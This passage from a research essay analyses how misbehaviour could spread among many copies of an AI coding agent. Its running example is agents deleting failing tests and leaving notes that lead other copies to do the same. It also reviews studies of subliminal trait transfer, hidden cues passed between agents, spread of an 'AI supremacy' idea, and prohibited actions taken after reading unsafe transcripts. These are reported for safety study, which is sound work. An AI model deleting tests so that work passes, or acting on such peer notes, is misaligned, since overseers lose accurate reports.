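| All copies of one model | 6 | 1.5 | Nearly 600 |
| Half and half, notes go to both models | 3 | 0.85 | About 20 |
| Half and half, notes go only to the same model | 3 | 1.5 | Nearly 300 |

Replacing half the copies halves the trigger's direct effect, but if the notes go to both models, it cuts the total number of deletions by a factor of almost 30, because R falls below one. Of the roughly 20 deletions that remain, about six come from the second model, which the broken test cannot affect, so a firm that looked only at the test could not explain them.

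The last row of the table shows that the firm must mix models among the agents that exchange notes, not only across the fleet as a whole. If agents send notes only to others on their own model, each note again reaches 10 copies, and R returns to 1.5 within each half. A tendency for agents to write to others on their own model (homophily) would therefore help the failure spread.

For uneven mixes, Wu and colleagues use a matrix. Each entry is the average number of agents on one model that a single misbehaving agent, on the same model or the other, causes to misbehave. R is the matrix's largest eigenvalue, the factor by which the number of newly misbehaving agents is multiplied each round once the proportions of the two models among them have settled. With the numbers above, R exceeds one when either model makes up more than about 65% of the fleet. The firm could therefore keep a clear majority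 of its agents on one model and failures would still die out, but only barely.

The less the models' susceptibilities overlap, the greater the benefit. With an even split, R stays below one only if agents act on the other model's notes with a probability below 0.05. At 0.12, R would be 1.35 and the failure would still grow. Ganesh and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, because different models may share more weaknesses than one would expect from their names.

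Variety also has less effect if it leaves the average susceptibility unchanged. Suppose one model acts on a note with probability 0.25 and the other with probability 0.05, whoever wrote it. R is still 1.5 in an evenly mixed fleet, although a large outbreak stops at about 42% of the agents instead of 58% because the more resistant half is harder to infect. *Unified Framework for Binary-Choice Dynamics* (2026) compared uniform and varied populations with the same average disposition, using a model in which people can catch a disease repeatedly. Variety made it easier for an epidemic to start by lowering the threshold, but reduced the level of infection when the disease was highly contagious.

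### Uniform crops and animals

In 1970, US farmers saw the danger of uniformity when southern corn leaf blight destroyed about 16% of the country's corn crop. Most of the hybrid seed planted that year had Texas male-sterile cytoplasm, a form of the material outside the cell nucleus that prevents a plant from producing fertile pollen. This made hybrid seed cheaper, because workers no longer had to remove the pollen-bearing tassels by hand. It also made the plants exceptionally vulnerable to a new race of the fungus that causes the blight.

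The corn's weakness existed before the new race of blight arrived. *The Corn Blight Problem* (Bauer) describes the blight as a minor disease in the United States until 1969 and gives the new race's origin as unknown. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) attributes the race to a natural mutation that researchers discovered in the Philippines in 1961 and that first appeared in the Corn Belt in 1969. A model's S(W) may likewise contain contexts that no agent encounters for years, so the absence of past failures is weak evidence that the weights are safe.

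Plant scientists in Wisconsin had seen a hint of the danger in a different disease, yellow leaf blight. They planted inbred lines that were genetically identical except that only one had Texas cytoplasm. According to the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Yellow Leaf Blight of Corn* (2025), only the plants with Texas cytoplasm were susceptible. Like giving two models the same broken test, the experiment changes the factor that all the plants in a field would share and holds everything else constant.

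The blight spread by both routes. Spores from outside could infect many plants separately, and the fungus then multiplied on those plants and spread to their neighbours. The plants' shared cytoplasm made them vulnerable either way. Sumner and Littrell, in *Influence of Tillage, Planting Date, Inoculum Survival, and Mixed Populations*, found that yield losses in mixed plots were directly proportional to the percentage of plants with Texas cytoplasm, as one would expect if the fungus reached nearly every plant and mainly harmed the susceptible ones. The losses didn't show the sharp drop seen in the fleet of agents when R falls below one, perhaps because the plots held so much fungus that the amount the plants added mattered little.

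The epidemic lasted only one year, and its lesson is disputed. *Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* presents it as an unlucky consequence of a useful technology, and rejects the usual account that breeders and seed companies made a catastrophic mistake by ignoring the dangers of uniformity. Even if the epidemic was bad luck, uniformity determined how much damage it could do.

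Evidence from other species suggests the corn epidemic was an extreme case of a more general pattern. Ekroth, Rafaluk-Mohr and King (2019), in *Host genetic diversity limits parasite success beyond agricultural systems*, combined 67 results from 23 studies and found that genetic diversity generally protects a population against infection. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, gathered 102 studies, many of them on crops, and found that in experiments diversity reduced parasitism by about 50% in crops and about 20% in other hosts.

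Gibson and Nguyen found no consistent relationship between diversity and parasitism in wild populations. One possible reason is that causation also runs the other way. Parasites that specialise in the most common type of host give rarer types an advantage, so heavy parasitism may make a population more diverse over time. A survey could then find many parasites in diverse populations even if diversity protects the hosts. A comparison of companies using one model with companies using several would have a similar problem if the companies with a history of failures were the ones that had diversified.

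The protection may also depend on how many host species the parasite infects. Paplauskas (2026), in *Conventional Wisdom Revised in Terms of a Diversity‐Uncertainty Model*, reanalysed 211 results from both collections, leaving out plants, and found a statistically significant benefit only against parasites that infect a single species. Ekroth and colleagues had found protection regardless of the number of species, so the question is not settled. The distinction makes sense for agents too, since mixing models should help most against a message that works on only one of them and little against a message that works on all.

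*Mind Viruses* reports that the idea of AI supremacy spread among agents on DeepSeek V3.2, Qwen 3.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, while agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 were immune. Benign ideas spread much more widely across the models. A fleet that combined Gemini and Claude agents might therefore limit the spread of AI supremacy but not of a benign idea such as enthusiasm for whales.

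### An infection that the host can write

Unlike the Texas corn, a fleet of copies can be infected by one copy's own output. The corn plants shared a weakness to a fungus that existed independently of them, so a field with no fungus in it would have stayed healthy, however uniform it was. Even if the firm blocked every malicious message from outside, one of its agents could still delete a hard test unprompted and write the note that sets off the others.

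Prion diseases are a closer parallel. A prion is a misfolded form of a protein that the body makes, and it causes normal copies of that protein to misfold. The first misfolding can occur spontaneously, and misfolding usually spreads best between proteins with the same or similar sequences. A failure can likewise spread among the coding agents without a foreign pathogen, if one agent fails and its output reaches others with the same susceptibility.

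The fungus also had to change before it could exploit Texas corn so effectively. A note from a copy may need no such adaptation, because its writer and reader have the same weights. The example gives copies the higher probability of 0.15 on this basis, but experiments have to check this assumption. The writer deleted the test after failing it several times, while the reader may have seen only the note, and their contexts can differ enough that the same reason persuades one and not the other.

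The planted messages in *Mind Viruses* and *Share-Borne AI Virus* are more like the fungus than a prion. In both, researchers used a search process to develop text that would spread. Their results show that a fleet of copies can sustain an infection, but not how often an agent would start one during ordinary work. There is some evidence that models can produce such text themselves. *Share-Borne AI Virus* cites a report by OpenAI that messages which copy themselves into emails and files emerged during adversarial training of its models, with no observed effect outside simulations. But adversarial training deliberately encourages attacks, so how often agents would write such messages unprompted remains unknown.

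## Experiments on whether models respond more to output from their own kind

The mixed fleet in the previous section relied on the assumption that an agent acts on a note from its own model with probability 0.15, but on one from another model with probability 0.02. If sharing weights itself makes a message more effective, that is an *own-kind effect*. But copies can also trigger each other often without this effect, if their model writes persuasive messages and is easily persuaded by messages from any source.

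Suppose agents on models A and B delete a test and write notes about it, and new agents on both models read the notes in otherwise identical contexts. The chance that a reader then deletes a test might be:

| | Reader on model A | Reader on model B |
|---|---:|---:|
| Note from model A | 30% | 12% |
| Note from model B | 20% | 8% |

Copies of A act on each other's notes most often, but their shared weights contribute nothing to this. A's notes are 1.5 times as effective as B's whichever model reads them, and agents on A are 2.5 times as likely as agents on B to act on either model's notes. Even agents on B follow A's notes more often than B's. Dividing the product of the two same-model chances by the product of the two cross-model chances isolates any own-kind effect. Here that gives (0.30 × 0.08) / (0.20 × 0.12) = 1, which means no effect. If sharing weights doubled a note's effectiveness,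 the ratio would be 4. The probabilities of 0.15 and 0.02 in the earlier example give a ratio of about 56, so the effect assumed there was very strong.

Researchers have looked for own-kind effects through two channels, training and context. Training a model on another model's output changes its weights, while reading that output in context leaves them fixed. The 1,000 coding agents can influence each other only through context while they work. What they write could later influence a new model through training, if a company trains its next model on it.

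### Traits that pass through random numbers

The best-known evidence is *subliminal learning*, in which a model trained on another model's output acquires a trait from it even though the output has nothing to do with the trait. Alex Cloud and colleagues described the effect in 2025 and published their study in *Nature* in 2026. They gave one model, the teacher, a trait such as a love of owls, either through instructions or through fine-tuning, which is further training on a small set of examples. The teacher then wrote lists of numbers, and the researchers filtered out anything that could refer to the trait. They fine-tuned a student, which started as a copy of the original model, on the remaining lists. The student became more likely to name owls as its favourite animal.

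Transfer mostly failed when teacher and student came from different models. Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about the case where the student starts with the same weights the teacher had before it acquired its trait. In a simplified version, let *d* be the small change in weights that gave the teacher its trait, and let the matrix *J* describe how the model's outputs respond to small changes in its weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*, and one small training step towards those outputs changes the student's weights in proportion to *JᵀJd*. The dot product of this step with *d* is a positive multiple of |*Jd*|², which cannot be negative. The step therefore never moves the student against the teacher's change and normally moves it in broadly the same direction, even if the outputs are numbers and the trait concerns owls.

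A student with different initial weights has a different matrix, and the dot product can have either sign, so the theorem neither guarantees transfer nor rules it out. The theorem also covers only a single small step and sets no minimum on how much of the trait transfers. Still, together with the failures of transfer between different models, it suggested that shared initial weights might be necessary.

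*Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud and colleagues also tried and failed to identify the trait by putting the teacher's number lists in a model's context. Training on these lists could therefore change a model even though reading them in context apparently did not reveal the trait.

Nature Asia notes another limitation: favourite animals and trees are simple traits. Later work has gone somewhat beyond them. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model became better at counting letters after training on a more capable teacher's answers to general instructions, while a control student stayed at the original accuracy of 26.6%. This result does not show whether a disposition to break rules would pass between models as easily as a fondness for owls.

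### Weaker transfer between different models

*Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports a direct comparison. A Qwen model instructed to love cats wrote one million number sequences, and the researchers trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on those sequences. After training, the Qwen student named cats in 57–80% of its answers, depending on the settings. The Llama student named cats in a few percent of its answers, up from none of 1,000 before training.

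Since only Qwen served as the teacher, Llama could be a poor student of any teacher. Hadley and Gultepe's results count against this, because their Llama students named the target animal almost every time after learning from Llama teachers. But *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found no subliminal learning in Llama 3.1. Differences in training settings may explain the conflict, and they make results from any single pair of models weak evidence.

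Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) tested many more pairs in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, using small research models from the Pythia and OLMo families, whose versions differ in known ways. For example, some versions had the same random starting weights but were trained on their text in a different order. The researchers found that the published Pythia models that were supposed to have different random starting weights did not, so they trained two new ones.

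A run counted as a success if the student favoured the teacher's animal more than did every control student, all of which had trained on numbers from a model without the trait. "Initial weights" in the table are the random values a model's weights have before any training, so models that share them may still have quite different weights when fine-tuning begins.

| Relation between teacher and student | Runs that beat every control | Median gain among those runs, in percentage points |
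|---|---:|---:|
| **Pythia:** same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same initial weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different initial weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Both different | 19% | 0.8 |
| **OLMo:** same model | 86% | 9.6 |
| Same initial weights, different training text | 37% | 2.1 |
| Different initial weights, same training text | 48% | 3.4 |
| Both different | 37% | 2.5 |
| **One Pythia, one OLMo** | 14% | 2.5 |

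Every kind of pair succeeded far more often than expected by chance. In the Pythia pairs that differed in both respects, 5,010 runs beat every control. By chance alone, the number of such runs would exceed 586 only 5% of the time. Subliminal learning therefore requires neither shared initial weights nor a shared architecture.

But the effect is much stronger when the teacher and student share a model. The gap between 35.3 points and 0.8 understates the difference, because the medians leave out unsuccessful runs, which were much more common between different models. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models also often required such long training that the students became worse at predicting ordinary text, though this did not happen with the OLMo models.

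The two families gave different results on which kind of similarity matters. Among Pythia models, sharing the random starting weights helped much more than sharing the order of the data, but among OLMo models, sharing the training text helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights. The similarity that matters here may therefore come partly from the training text.

The advantage of sharing a model can also disappear. Tang and colleagues had the student write the text and trained it on the teacher's probabilities for every possible next token, instead of training it on text the teacher had written. Preferences passed between different Pythia models, with no consistent advantage for same-model pairs. In a further test of 30 pairs of different models, of various sizes and families, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26. In 13 of the 30, the student learned more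 from the different model than from a teacher built on its own model.

A likely reason is that the probabilities include those for words such as "bear", which mean the same to both models. When the researchers used only the teacher's most likely tokens and removed animal names, transfer from a smaller Pythia model to a larger one almost vanished, while some transfer between copies of the same model remained. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* also cites several studies in which preferences crossed between model families more readily through ordinary prose than through numbers.

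The own-kind effect seems to be strongest when the data mean nothing to other models. Any model can understand a note that recommends deleting a test, so the experiments with numbers are weak evidence that copies would find such a note especially convincing.

### Good teachers and good students

Tang and colleagues also found that transfer can be much stronger in one direction, even between models of the same size and architecture. With the probability-based method, the smallest Pythia model passed its preference to every larger one up to 2.8 billion parameters, but acquired little from any of them.

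To see how the abilities to transmit and acquire a trait develop, they paired checkpoints (versions of a model saved at different points in its training). In all 33 sets of pairs, teachers built on a very early checkpoint passed a preference to students built on later ones. Teachers built on later checkpoints had a stronger preference but passed almost none of it to students built on the early one. The ability to transmit a trait had therefore appeared before the ability to acquire it.

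For Pythia students that learned from numbers, a simple formula accounted for 90–97% of the variation in data the researchers had held back. It multiplied one factor for the teacher by another for the student, with a correction for how close together the two checkpoints were in training. The two factors resemble infectivity and susceptibility in livestock, and only the correction depends on similarity. All the checkpoints in each set came from the same model's training, however, so the formula may fit unrelated models less well.

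A weak result between copies therefore does not mean that a model is safe to learn from. The model may teach well but learn poorly, in which case another model could pick up more from it than its own copies do.

### Why sharing a model might help

Hadley and Gultepe argue that the signal consists of accidental associations in the weights. A model that prefers owls may write slightly different numbers because of these associations, and a copy has the same ones, so training on the numbers makes the copy prefer owls too. To test this, they added random noise to a model's weights and used the noisy version as both teacher and student. The noise should have obscured any meaningful connection between the numbers and the animal, but the students' preferences shifted 1.9 times as much as without noise in Gemma and 1.3 times as much in Llama.

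They conclude that teacher and student must start from the same weights. Tang and colleagues' results contradict this but are compatible with a weaker version, in which unrelated models share some of these associations, but far fewer than copies do.

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes instead that the student learns to reproduce the teacher's steering vector, a direction in a model's internal activity that pushes its answers towards a trait. Vectors helped to predict a model's output most reliably when they came from that same model, which would explain why transfer is weaker between models. Traits that the vectors could not induce also failed to transfer, but Tang and colleagues no longer detected this relationship after accounting for how strongly the teacher preferred its animal. Hadley and Gultepe found that students reproduced a steering vector if the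 researchers had used one to give the teacher its trait, but not if they had used instructions, so there may be more than one mechanism.

It is also unclear which feature of the numbers carries the signal. Tang and colleagues replaced a teacher's numbers with random ones that matched only how often the teacher used each number. This preserved 40–92% of the transfer in Pythia but only 5–36% in OLMo. Earlier studies of larger models had found that shuffling the numbers removed most of the effect. A student with different weights may pick up the signal more easily if frequencies carry it than if it depends on subtle patterns in whole sequences.

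Nief and colleagues consider the whole effect fragile. They trained students with LoRA, a common method that freezes the original weights and trains a small addition to them. Transfer was strongest when the addition was moderately sized and disappeared when they trained all the weights instead. Tang and colleagues did find transfer after training all the weights of a Pythia model, so the effect can occur without LoRA, but it clearly depends on how the training is done.

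Nief and colleagues also report a finding that matters more for copies of one model. They trained a Qwen model on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves, under instructions that called the student ChatGPT. When they later asked the student for its favourite animal, it named wolves in 97.9% of its answers under the same instructions, but in 0.9% under instructions that called it Qwen. The weights were identical in both cases, so a trait learned in training can dominate a model's answers in one context and almost never appear in another.

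### What a model takes from another's messages

Hidden signals can still affect models when their weights are fixed. Weckbecker, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Thought Virus*, gave the first of six agents a hidden cue that favoured a particular animal without mentioning it. The agents then talked in a chain, each with the next, and the researchers discarded the rare conversations that named the animal. For lions, the average cue made the first agent 427 times as likely as usual to name a lion as its favourite animal, and the sixth agent 3.1 times as likely.

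Part of that increase was unrelated to lions, because conversations about arbitrary cues also shifted the agents' answers. Compared with arbitrary cues, the chosen cues had a detectable effect on the sixth agent for three of the ten animals tested. In a related experiment on truthfulness, the effect was much smaller. The first agent's accuracy differed by one percentage point between cues chosen to make agents more truthful and cues chosen to make them less truthful, and the third agent's differed by 0.4 points.

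All six agents in a chain were copies of one model, and Weckbecker and colleagues did not test a chain that mixed models. They expect the link between a cue and an animal to be specific to each model, so another model might repeat the cue without acquiring the preference. If so, copies would share associations that other models lack, which an own-kind effect in context requires.

Some evidence counts against such a code. *Model Hypnosis* (Boix-Adsera and Tessler, 2026) found that many weak and seemingly irrelevant cues in a prompt can together control a model's answer. In one case, the cues changed the answer to a moral question from "no" (94% probability) to "yes" (above 99%). Cues identified on one model often pushed other models in the same direction. These cues differ in kind from those in *Thought Virus*, so both findings may be correct, but it would be unwise to assume that only copies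 respond to hidden signals.

The effect of a message with an open meaning depends heavily on which model reads it. Besides the shared coding project, Papadopoulos and colleagues studied agents that met in pairs, exchanged messages, and then lost their context except for what they had saved in files. Messages developed on Claude Haiku 4.5 usually also worked on Gemini 3 Flash. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was completely resistant to them, while GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as Haiku. GPT-5.4 had been immune to the idea of AI supremacy in the coding project, so a model that resists one message in one setting may accept a different message in another.

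These comparisons show how much readers differ, but not whether they respond more to output from their own kind. The original messages came from a search that used another model to write variants, and each chain then consisted of copies of a single model. As agents passed an idea along in their own words, it often changed into something they found more acceptable. The weaker version could keep spreading as readily as before, even when little of the original idea remained. Copies might in this way adapt a message to the weights they share, which could produce an own-kind effect. Researchers could test this by taking a message after ten rounds among Gemini agents and checking whether it works better on another Gemini agent than on a Claude agent.

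Context can counteract the susceptibility that copies share. The short warning that made agents almost immune kept working when the researchers tried to develop messages to overcome it. In many cases, the warned agent persuaded the affected one to remove the idea from its files. So two agents with the same weights can influence each other in opposite directions, depending on what each has read. Telling agents that a message came from a social network also made them more suspicious of it.

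The experiment by Wu and colleagues is closer to the coding-agent case because it measured prohibited actions. The modified Qwen that wrote the unsafe transcripts was also one of the four models that inherited them. It then took the prohibited action in 95% of runs, the highest rate of the four, which might look like a stronger response to its own output.

But with its weakened refusals, Qwen also took the prohibited action in 90% of runs when the researchers simply asked. The transcript added only five percentage points, compared with 45 for DeepSeek V4 Flash and 30 and 35 for two GLM models. That doesn't prove that copies respond less to their own kind either. Qwen had declined the researchers' direct request in only two of the 20 scenarios, and it took the action in both after inheriting the transcript, so there was almost no room for a larger increase. No other model wrote transcripts,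 so the experiment fills in only one row of a table like the one with models A and B.

### Comparisons of same-model and mixed pairs

Two experiments compare same-model and mixed pairs in context, though both concern judgments. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) asked chains of three agents whether 32 Taiwanese officials should be removed in the 2025 recall votes. Every agent had the same official evidence, and each passed its stance and reasons to the next. In some chains, the first agent also read ten slanted social media comments. Each chain either combined GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash or used three copies of one of them.

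Agents repeated the stance they received in 76% of handoffs from the same model and 53% of those from a different one. Two copies might agree through a common cause, because the same evidence leads them to the same conclusion, and not through influence. Given only the official evidence, the three models leaned differently. GPT-4.1 was clearly against removal on average, while Gemini was almost neutral. A copy would therefore have agreed with the sender more often than a different model would, even without being persuaded, so the gap between 76% and 53% is not clear evidence that models respond more to output from their own kind.

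Hsu and colleagues also detected no difference between chains of copies and mixed chains in how far the slanted comments' influence spread, although 32 cases may be too few to reveal a modest one. On a scale from −1 to +1, the comments moved the first agent by an average of 0.17 towards removal, and more than half of that shift was gone by the third agent. Which model read the comments mattered more, since Claude moved about four times as far as Gemini.

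The influence that did get through came mostly from the agents' reasons. When an agent passed on only its stance and confidence, without its reasons, later agents departed from their own judgment by an average of 0.021, down from 0.097. This fits the idea that one copy can write a reason that other copies find persuasive, but different models may find it just as persuasive.

In *Peer Influence across Heterogeneous AI Models*, Laustsen, Petersen and colleagues (2026) had models classify short texts, for example as sarcastic or literal. When two models disagreed, the researchers showed one the other's answer and explanation and had it answer again. They repeated every step ten times and measured how far the probability of that model's answer shifted. They compared pairs of copies with mixed pairs of the largest models from four families.

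OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b appeared to respond more to its own kind. It was between 17% and 79% less susceptible to other models than to its own copies, depending on the task. Llama 70B showed the reverse and was between 13% and 27% more susceptible to other models. The difference was smaller for Gemma and Qwen.

Even the result for gpt-oss-20b may have a different explanation. Two copies of a model can disagree only about texts on which the model's answers vary, whereas two different models can disagree even when each is quite certain. The pairs of copies may therefore have been tested on different texts from the mixed pairs. Laustsen and colleagues corrected for random variation, for each model's bias towards one answer, and for how often each kind of disagreement occurred, but the texts could still have differed in other ways. Models may be easier to sway on texts where they are uncertain, although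 across models the most consistent were the most susceptible.

Which model read an explanation mattered more than which model wrote it. Average susceptibility varied about twice as much between models and tasks as average persuasiveness did, and Gemma was the most easily swayed on every task, whichever model had written the explanation. For the firm with the coding agents, this and the results on warnings favour choosing a model that resists bad advice and telling it to be suspicious of such advice. There is less evidence that mixing models would help simply because notes would then often come from a different model.

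Neither experiment shows whether an agent is more likely to break a rule because a copy of itself recommended it. Testing that would require two models whose agents delete tests during ordinary work and write their own notes about it. New agents on both models would then be given the same task and files. Some would read a note from one model or the other, and the rest would read no note, to measure how many would have deleted the test anyway. Wu and colleagues suggest part of this: capturing a model's natural failures and replaying them to the same model. Replaying each model's failures to both models would cover all four combinations of source and reader.

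## Why joint failures alone do not reveal the cause

An experiment like that takes time, so a firm that finds 300 deleted tests in the evening starts with a list of the agents that failed. Even a long list does not show that the misbehaviour spread, because copies of one model often fail together without any contact. Contagion and a common cause can also produce exactly the same pattern of failures, a problem statisticians first met when they studied factory accidents.

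### Joint failures without contact

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj gave pairs of agents 18,000 small retail and financial missions, such as applying a refund policy or checking a payment against a limit. The first agent handed its work to the second, and a program checked whether each had met its requirements. A failure could be an arithmetic mistake or a broken rule. The first agent always ran on Mistral Small, a mid-sized open model. The second ran on the same model in 6,000 missions, on a smaller model from the same company in another 6,000, and on Google's Gemma in the remaining 6,000.

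When both agents were copies of Mistral Small, the first failed 39.4% of its missions and the second 37.2%. Both failed the same mission 36.3% of the time, compared with about 14.6% expected if their failures had been independent. Of the 2,418 missions that at least one agent failed, both failed 2,177 (90.0%). The odds that the second agent failed were about 784 times as high when the first had failed as when it had succeeded. The natural logarithm of this odds ratio is 6.66, where zero would mean no association.

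Contagion could explain this, because the second agent read the first one's work and could have built on a wrong total. But Bhardwaj and colleagues also ran missions in which three agents worked separately and a program combined their answers. Two of the three were always copies of Mistral Small. When at least one of these two failed a mission, both failed 83–85% of the time (log odds ratio 5.1–5.3). So most of the overlap seen with the handoff also occurred when the agents had no contact.

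Subtracting the 83–85% from the 90% does not give a reliable measure of contagion. The two arrangements differed in other ways, and the subtraction would miss any case in which the second agent copied a mistake it would also have made alone.

Replacing the second agent's model weakened the association. In the handoff missions, the log odds ratio fell to 4.88 with the smaller Mistral model and 4.67 with Gemma. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted that changing the vendor as well as the model would weaken it further, but the difference between the two substitutes is within the margin of error, and the missions without contact showed no consistent effect of vendor. They tried only one substitute from each vendor, so the results are little evidence about vendors in general. The substitutes also differed from Mistral Small in ability, which makes it harder to attribute the weaker association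 solely to different weaknesses.

Ranking the models by their percentages of joint failures would have been misleading. When either agent failed, both failed 73.6% of the time with the smaller Mistral model and 79.5% with Gemma, suggesting that a change of vendor made joint failure more likely. But the smaller Mistral model failed about half of its missions, often alone, and each failure alone lowered the percentage. A firm that compares fleets this way may therefore be measuring the agents' capability rather than how closely their failures are linked.

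### Hard missions as a shared trigger

Agents on different vendors' models also failed together when they had no contact. Neither contagion nor identical weights can explain that, so the missions are the most likely cause.

Suppose 40% of missions are hard, and any agent fails a hard mission with probability 0.9 and an easy one with probability 0.05. Two agents work separately, and neither one's failure on a given mission affects the other's chances. Each agent fails 39% of the missions. Both fail on 0.4 × 0.9² + 0.6 × 0.05² = 32.6% of them, so when at least one fails, both do about 72% of the time. The odds ratio is about 43, but the association is zero among the hard missions alone and among the easy ones alone. Hard missions are a shared trigger for failure, and pooling them with easy ones creates the association.

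Shared weights can strengthen this pattern because they help determine which missions are hard for a model. If one copy of Mistral Small gets a refund rule wrong, another copy probably will too, while Gemma may handle the rule well and fail on other missions. Bhardwaj and colleagues also used nearly deterministic sampling, so two copies with the same mission would often have produced much the same answer. Copies would probably agree less with more random sampling.

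Research on benchmark questions has tried to separate the effect of question difficulty from the effect of similarity between models. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, Goel and colleagues and Kim and colleagues both found in 2025 that models from different providers choose the same wrong answer more often than their error rates predict. Choosing the same wrong answer is better evidence of similarity than failing the same question, because two models can fail a question in different ways. But on some questions almost every model chooses the same wrong answer, so this agreement can also result from the question itself.

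Tieman and Markou, who wrote that paper, therefore compared 38 models on ten families of benchmarks. For each pair, they corrected for how often the other 36 models chose each wrong answer. They also used a compression program to measure how similarly two models write. The better two models' answers to open-ended prompts compress together than separately, the more patterns the models have in common. Pairs with less in common shared fewer wrong answers on all ten families, even after controls for ability and similarity in meaning. The average partial correlation was modest, at −0.22.

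Similar models seem to share weaknesses that question difficulty does not explain. In teams of five that voted on each answer, choosing members that wrote differently from one another cut wrong answers by about a tenth compared with equally capable teams. The models in the study did not exchange messages, so none of their shared errors came from contagion while they worked.

### When errors share an outcome

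A high correlation can also result from how researchers measure errors. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no). The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, and Spiro concludes from this that the three models act almost as one forecaster.

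The correlation of 0.77 between the models' errors isn't good evidence of how much bias they share, because the same outcome enters both errors. Two independent random-number generators that pick forecasts uniformly between 0 and 1 would have errors almost as correlated. If half the questions resolve yes, the outcome contributes a variance of 1/4 to both generators' errors, and each generator adds an independent variance of 1/12. The correlation is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12) = 0.75, although the forecasts are unrelated. The real models were far more accurate than these generators, and all three tended to overestimate the chance of a yes, so they may well share biases.

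Spiro also tested whether models had influenced people's forecasts. On 179 questions that were open before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, the Metaculus community's forecasts moved somewhat towards the models' forecasts, with a correlation of 0.20. People might have been copying the models. But news might also have moved people's forecasts towards the eventual outcome, and the models, which Spiro consulted years later, could have learned the same news in training. When Spiro controlled for movement towards the outcome, the remaining association with the models' forecasts was not statistically significant.

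That result does not rule out influence. The study had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters are also more accurate than the models, so they have little reason to copy the models' forecasts.

### Pólya's urn and a hidden failure rate

Even with better measurements, joint failures alone would not reveal their cause. The mathematician George Pólya studied a simple model of contagion in which an urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone repeatedly draws a ball at random and returns it with another of the same colour. If each draw stands for an agent and red means that the agent fails, every failure makes the next one more likely. The probability that the first three agents all fail is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4.

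In a *mixture model*, by contrast, something outside the agents sets one hidden failure rate for the whole fleet, and each agent then fails at that rate independently of the others. Suppose the rate, θ, is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. For a given θ, three agents all fail with probability θ³, and the average of θ³ over all possible rates is also 1/4. If the rate were always 1/2, the probability would be only 1/8.

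| What the first three agents do | Pólya's urn (contagion) | Hidden rate (common cause) | Fixed rate of 1/2 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All three fail | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |
| Two fail, in a particular order | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| One fails, in a particular order | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/8 |
| None fails | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/8 |

The match holds for any number of agents. In the urn, the probability of a particular sequence of *n* agents in which *k* fail is a product of *n* fractions. Whatever the order, the numerators are 1, 2, …, *k* for the failures and 1, 2, …, *n* − *k* for the successes, and the denominators are 2, 3, …, *n* + 1. The product is therefore *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!. In the mixture model, the probability is the integral of θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ from 0 to 1, which has the same value.

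Even a firm that ran a million fleets and recorded every pattern of failure therefore could not tell the two models apart. Both models also give the same probability that the next agent will fail. After three failures, the urn contains four red balls and one black, so the next agent fails with probability 4/5. In the mixture model, three failures are evidence of a high hidden rate, and the next agent again fails with probability 4/5.

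Changing the starting numbers of balls gives less extreme examples. If the urn starts with three red balls and seven black ones, an average of 300 agents in a fleet of 1,000 fail, with a standard deviation of about 139. A hidden failure rate that follows the corresponding distribution, with a mean of 0.3, gives the same result. Independent failures at a fixed rate of 0.3 would have a standard deviation of only 14.5. Over many days, a firm could easily tell that the failures were not independent at a fixed rate, but not whether they were contagious.

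Contagion can also reproduce the failure patterns of a common cause. Suppose the hidden failure rate is 0.1 on half of all days and 0.5 on the others. The first agent fails with probability 0.3. The next agent fails with probability 0.43 if the first failed and 0.24 if it succeeded. If agents instead saw earlier agents' results and failed with exactly these probabilities, and with the corresponding ones for longer histories, contagion would produce the same patterns as the hidden rate.

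### Accident proneness and contagion

Greenwood and Yule (1920) encountered this problem in British munitions factories, in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings*. They wanted to know whether workers who had several accidents were just unlucky. Among about 650 women who made six-inch shells for five weeks, 447 had no accident and 26 had three or more. If every worker had faced the same constant risk, about 406 would have had none and eight would have had three or more.

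They considered that an accident might change a worker's later risk, or that some workers might have been at greater risk from the start. They suspected that "in reality both factors would be involved". But their general equations for a risk that changes after each accident were too laborious to be of much use, while those for workers with different risks were simple. The simpler equations predicted that 442 women would have no accident and about 21 would have three or more, close to the real numbers.

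These equations assume that each worker has accidents at random at a constant rate, and that the rates vary between workers according to a skewed curve called a gamma distribution. Accident counts then follow a negative binomial distribution. The good fit seemed to favour the idea that some workers are accident-prone. But Pólya's urn gives the same distribution when there are many draws and red is rare, so a process in which accidents cause further accidents could have fitted equally well.

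In the abstract of *On a general class of "contagious" distributions*, Feller (1943) grouped distributions studied by Greenwood and Yule, Pólya, and Neyman into a single class. Feller also distinguished true contagion, in which one event makes another more likely, from apparent contagion, which arises because members of a population differ. A distribution can belong to Feller's class even if no contagion produced it.

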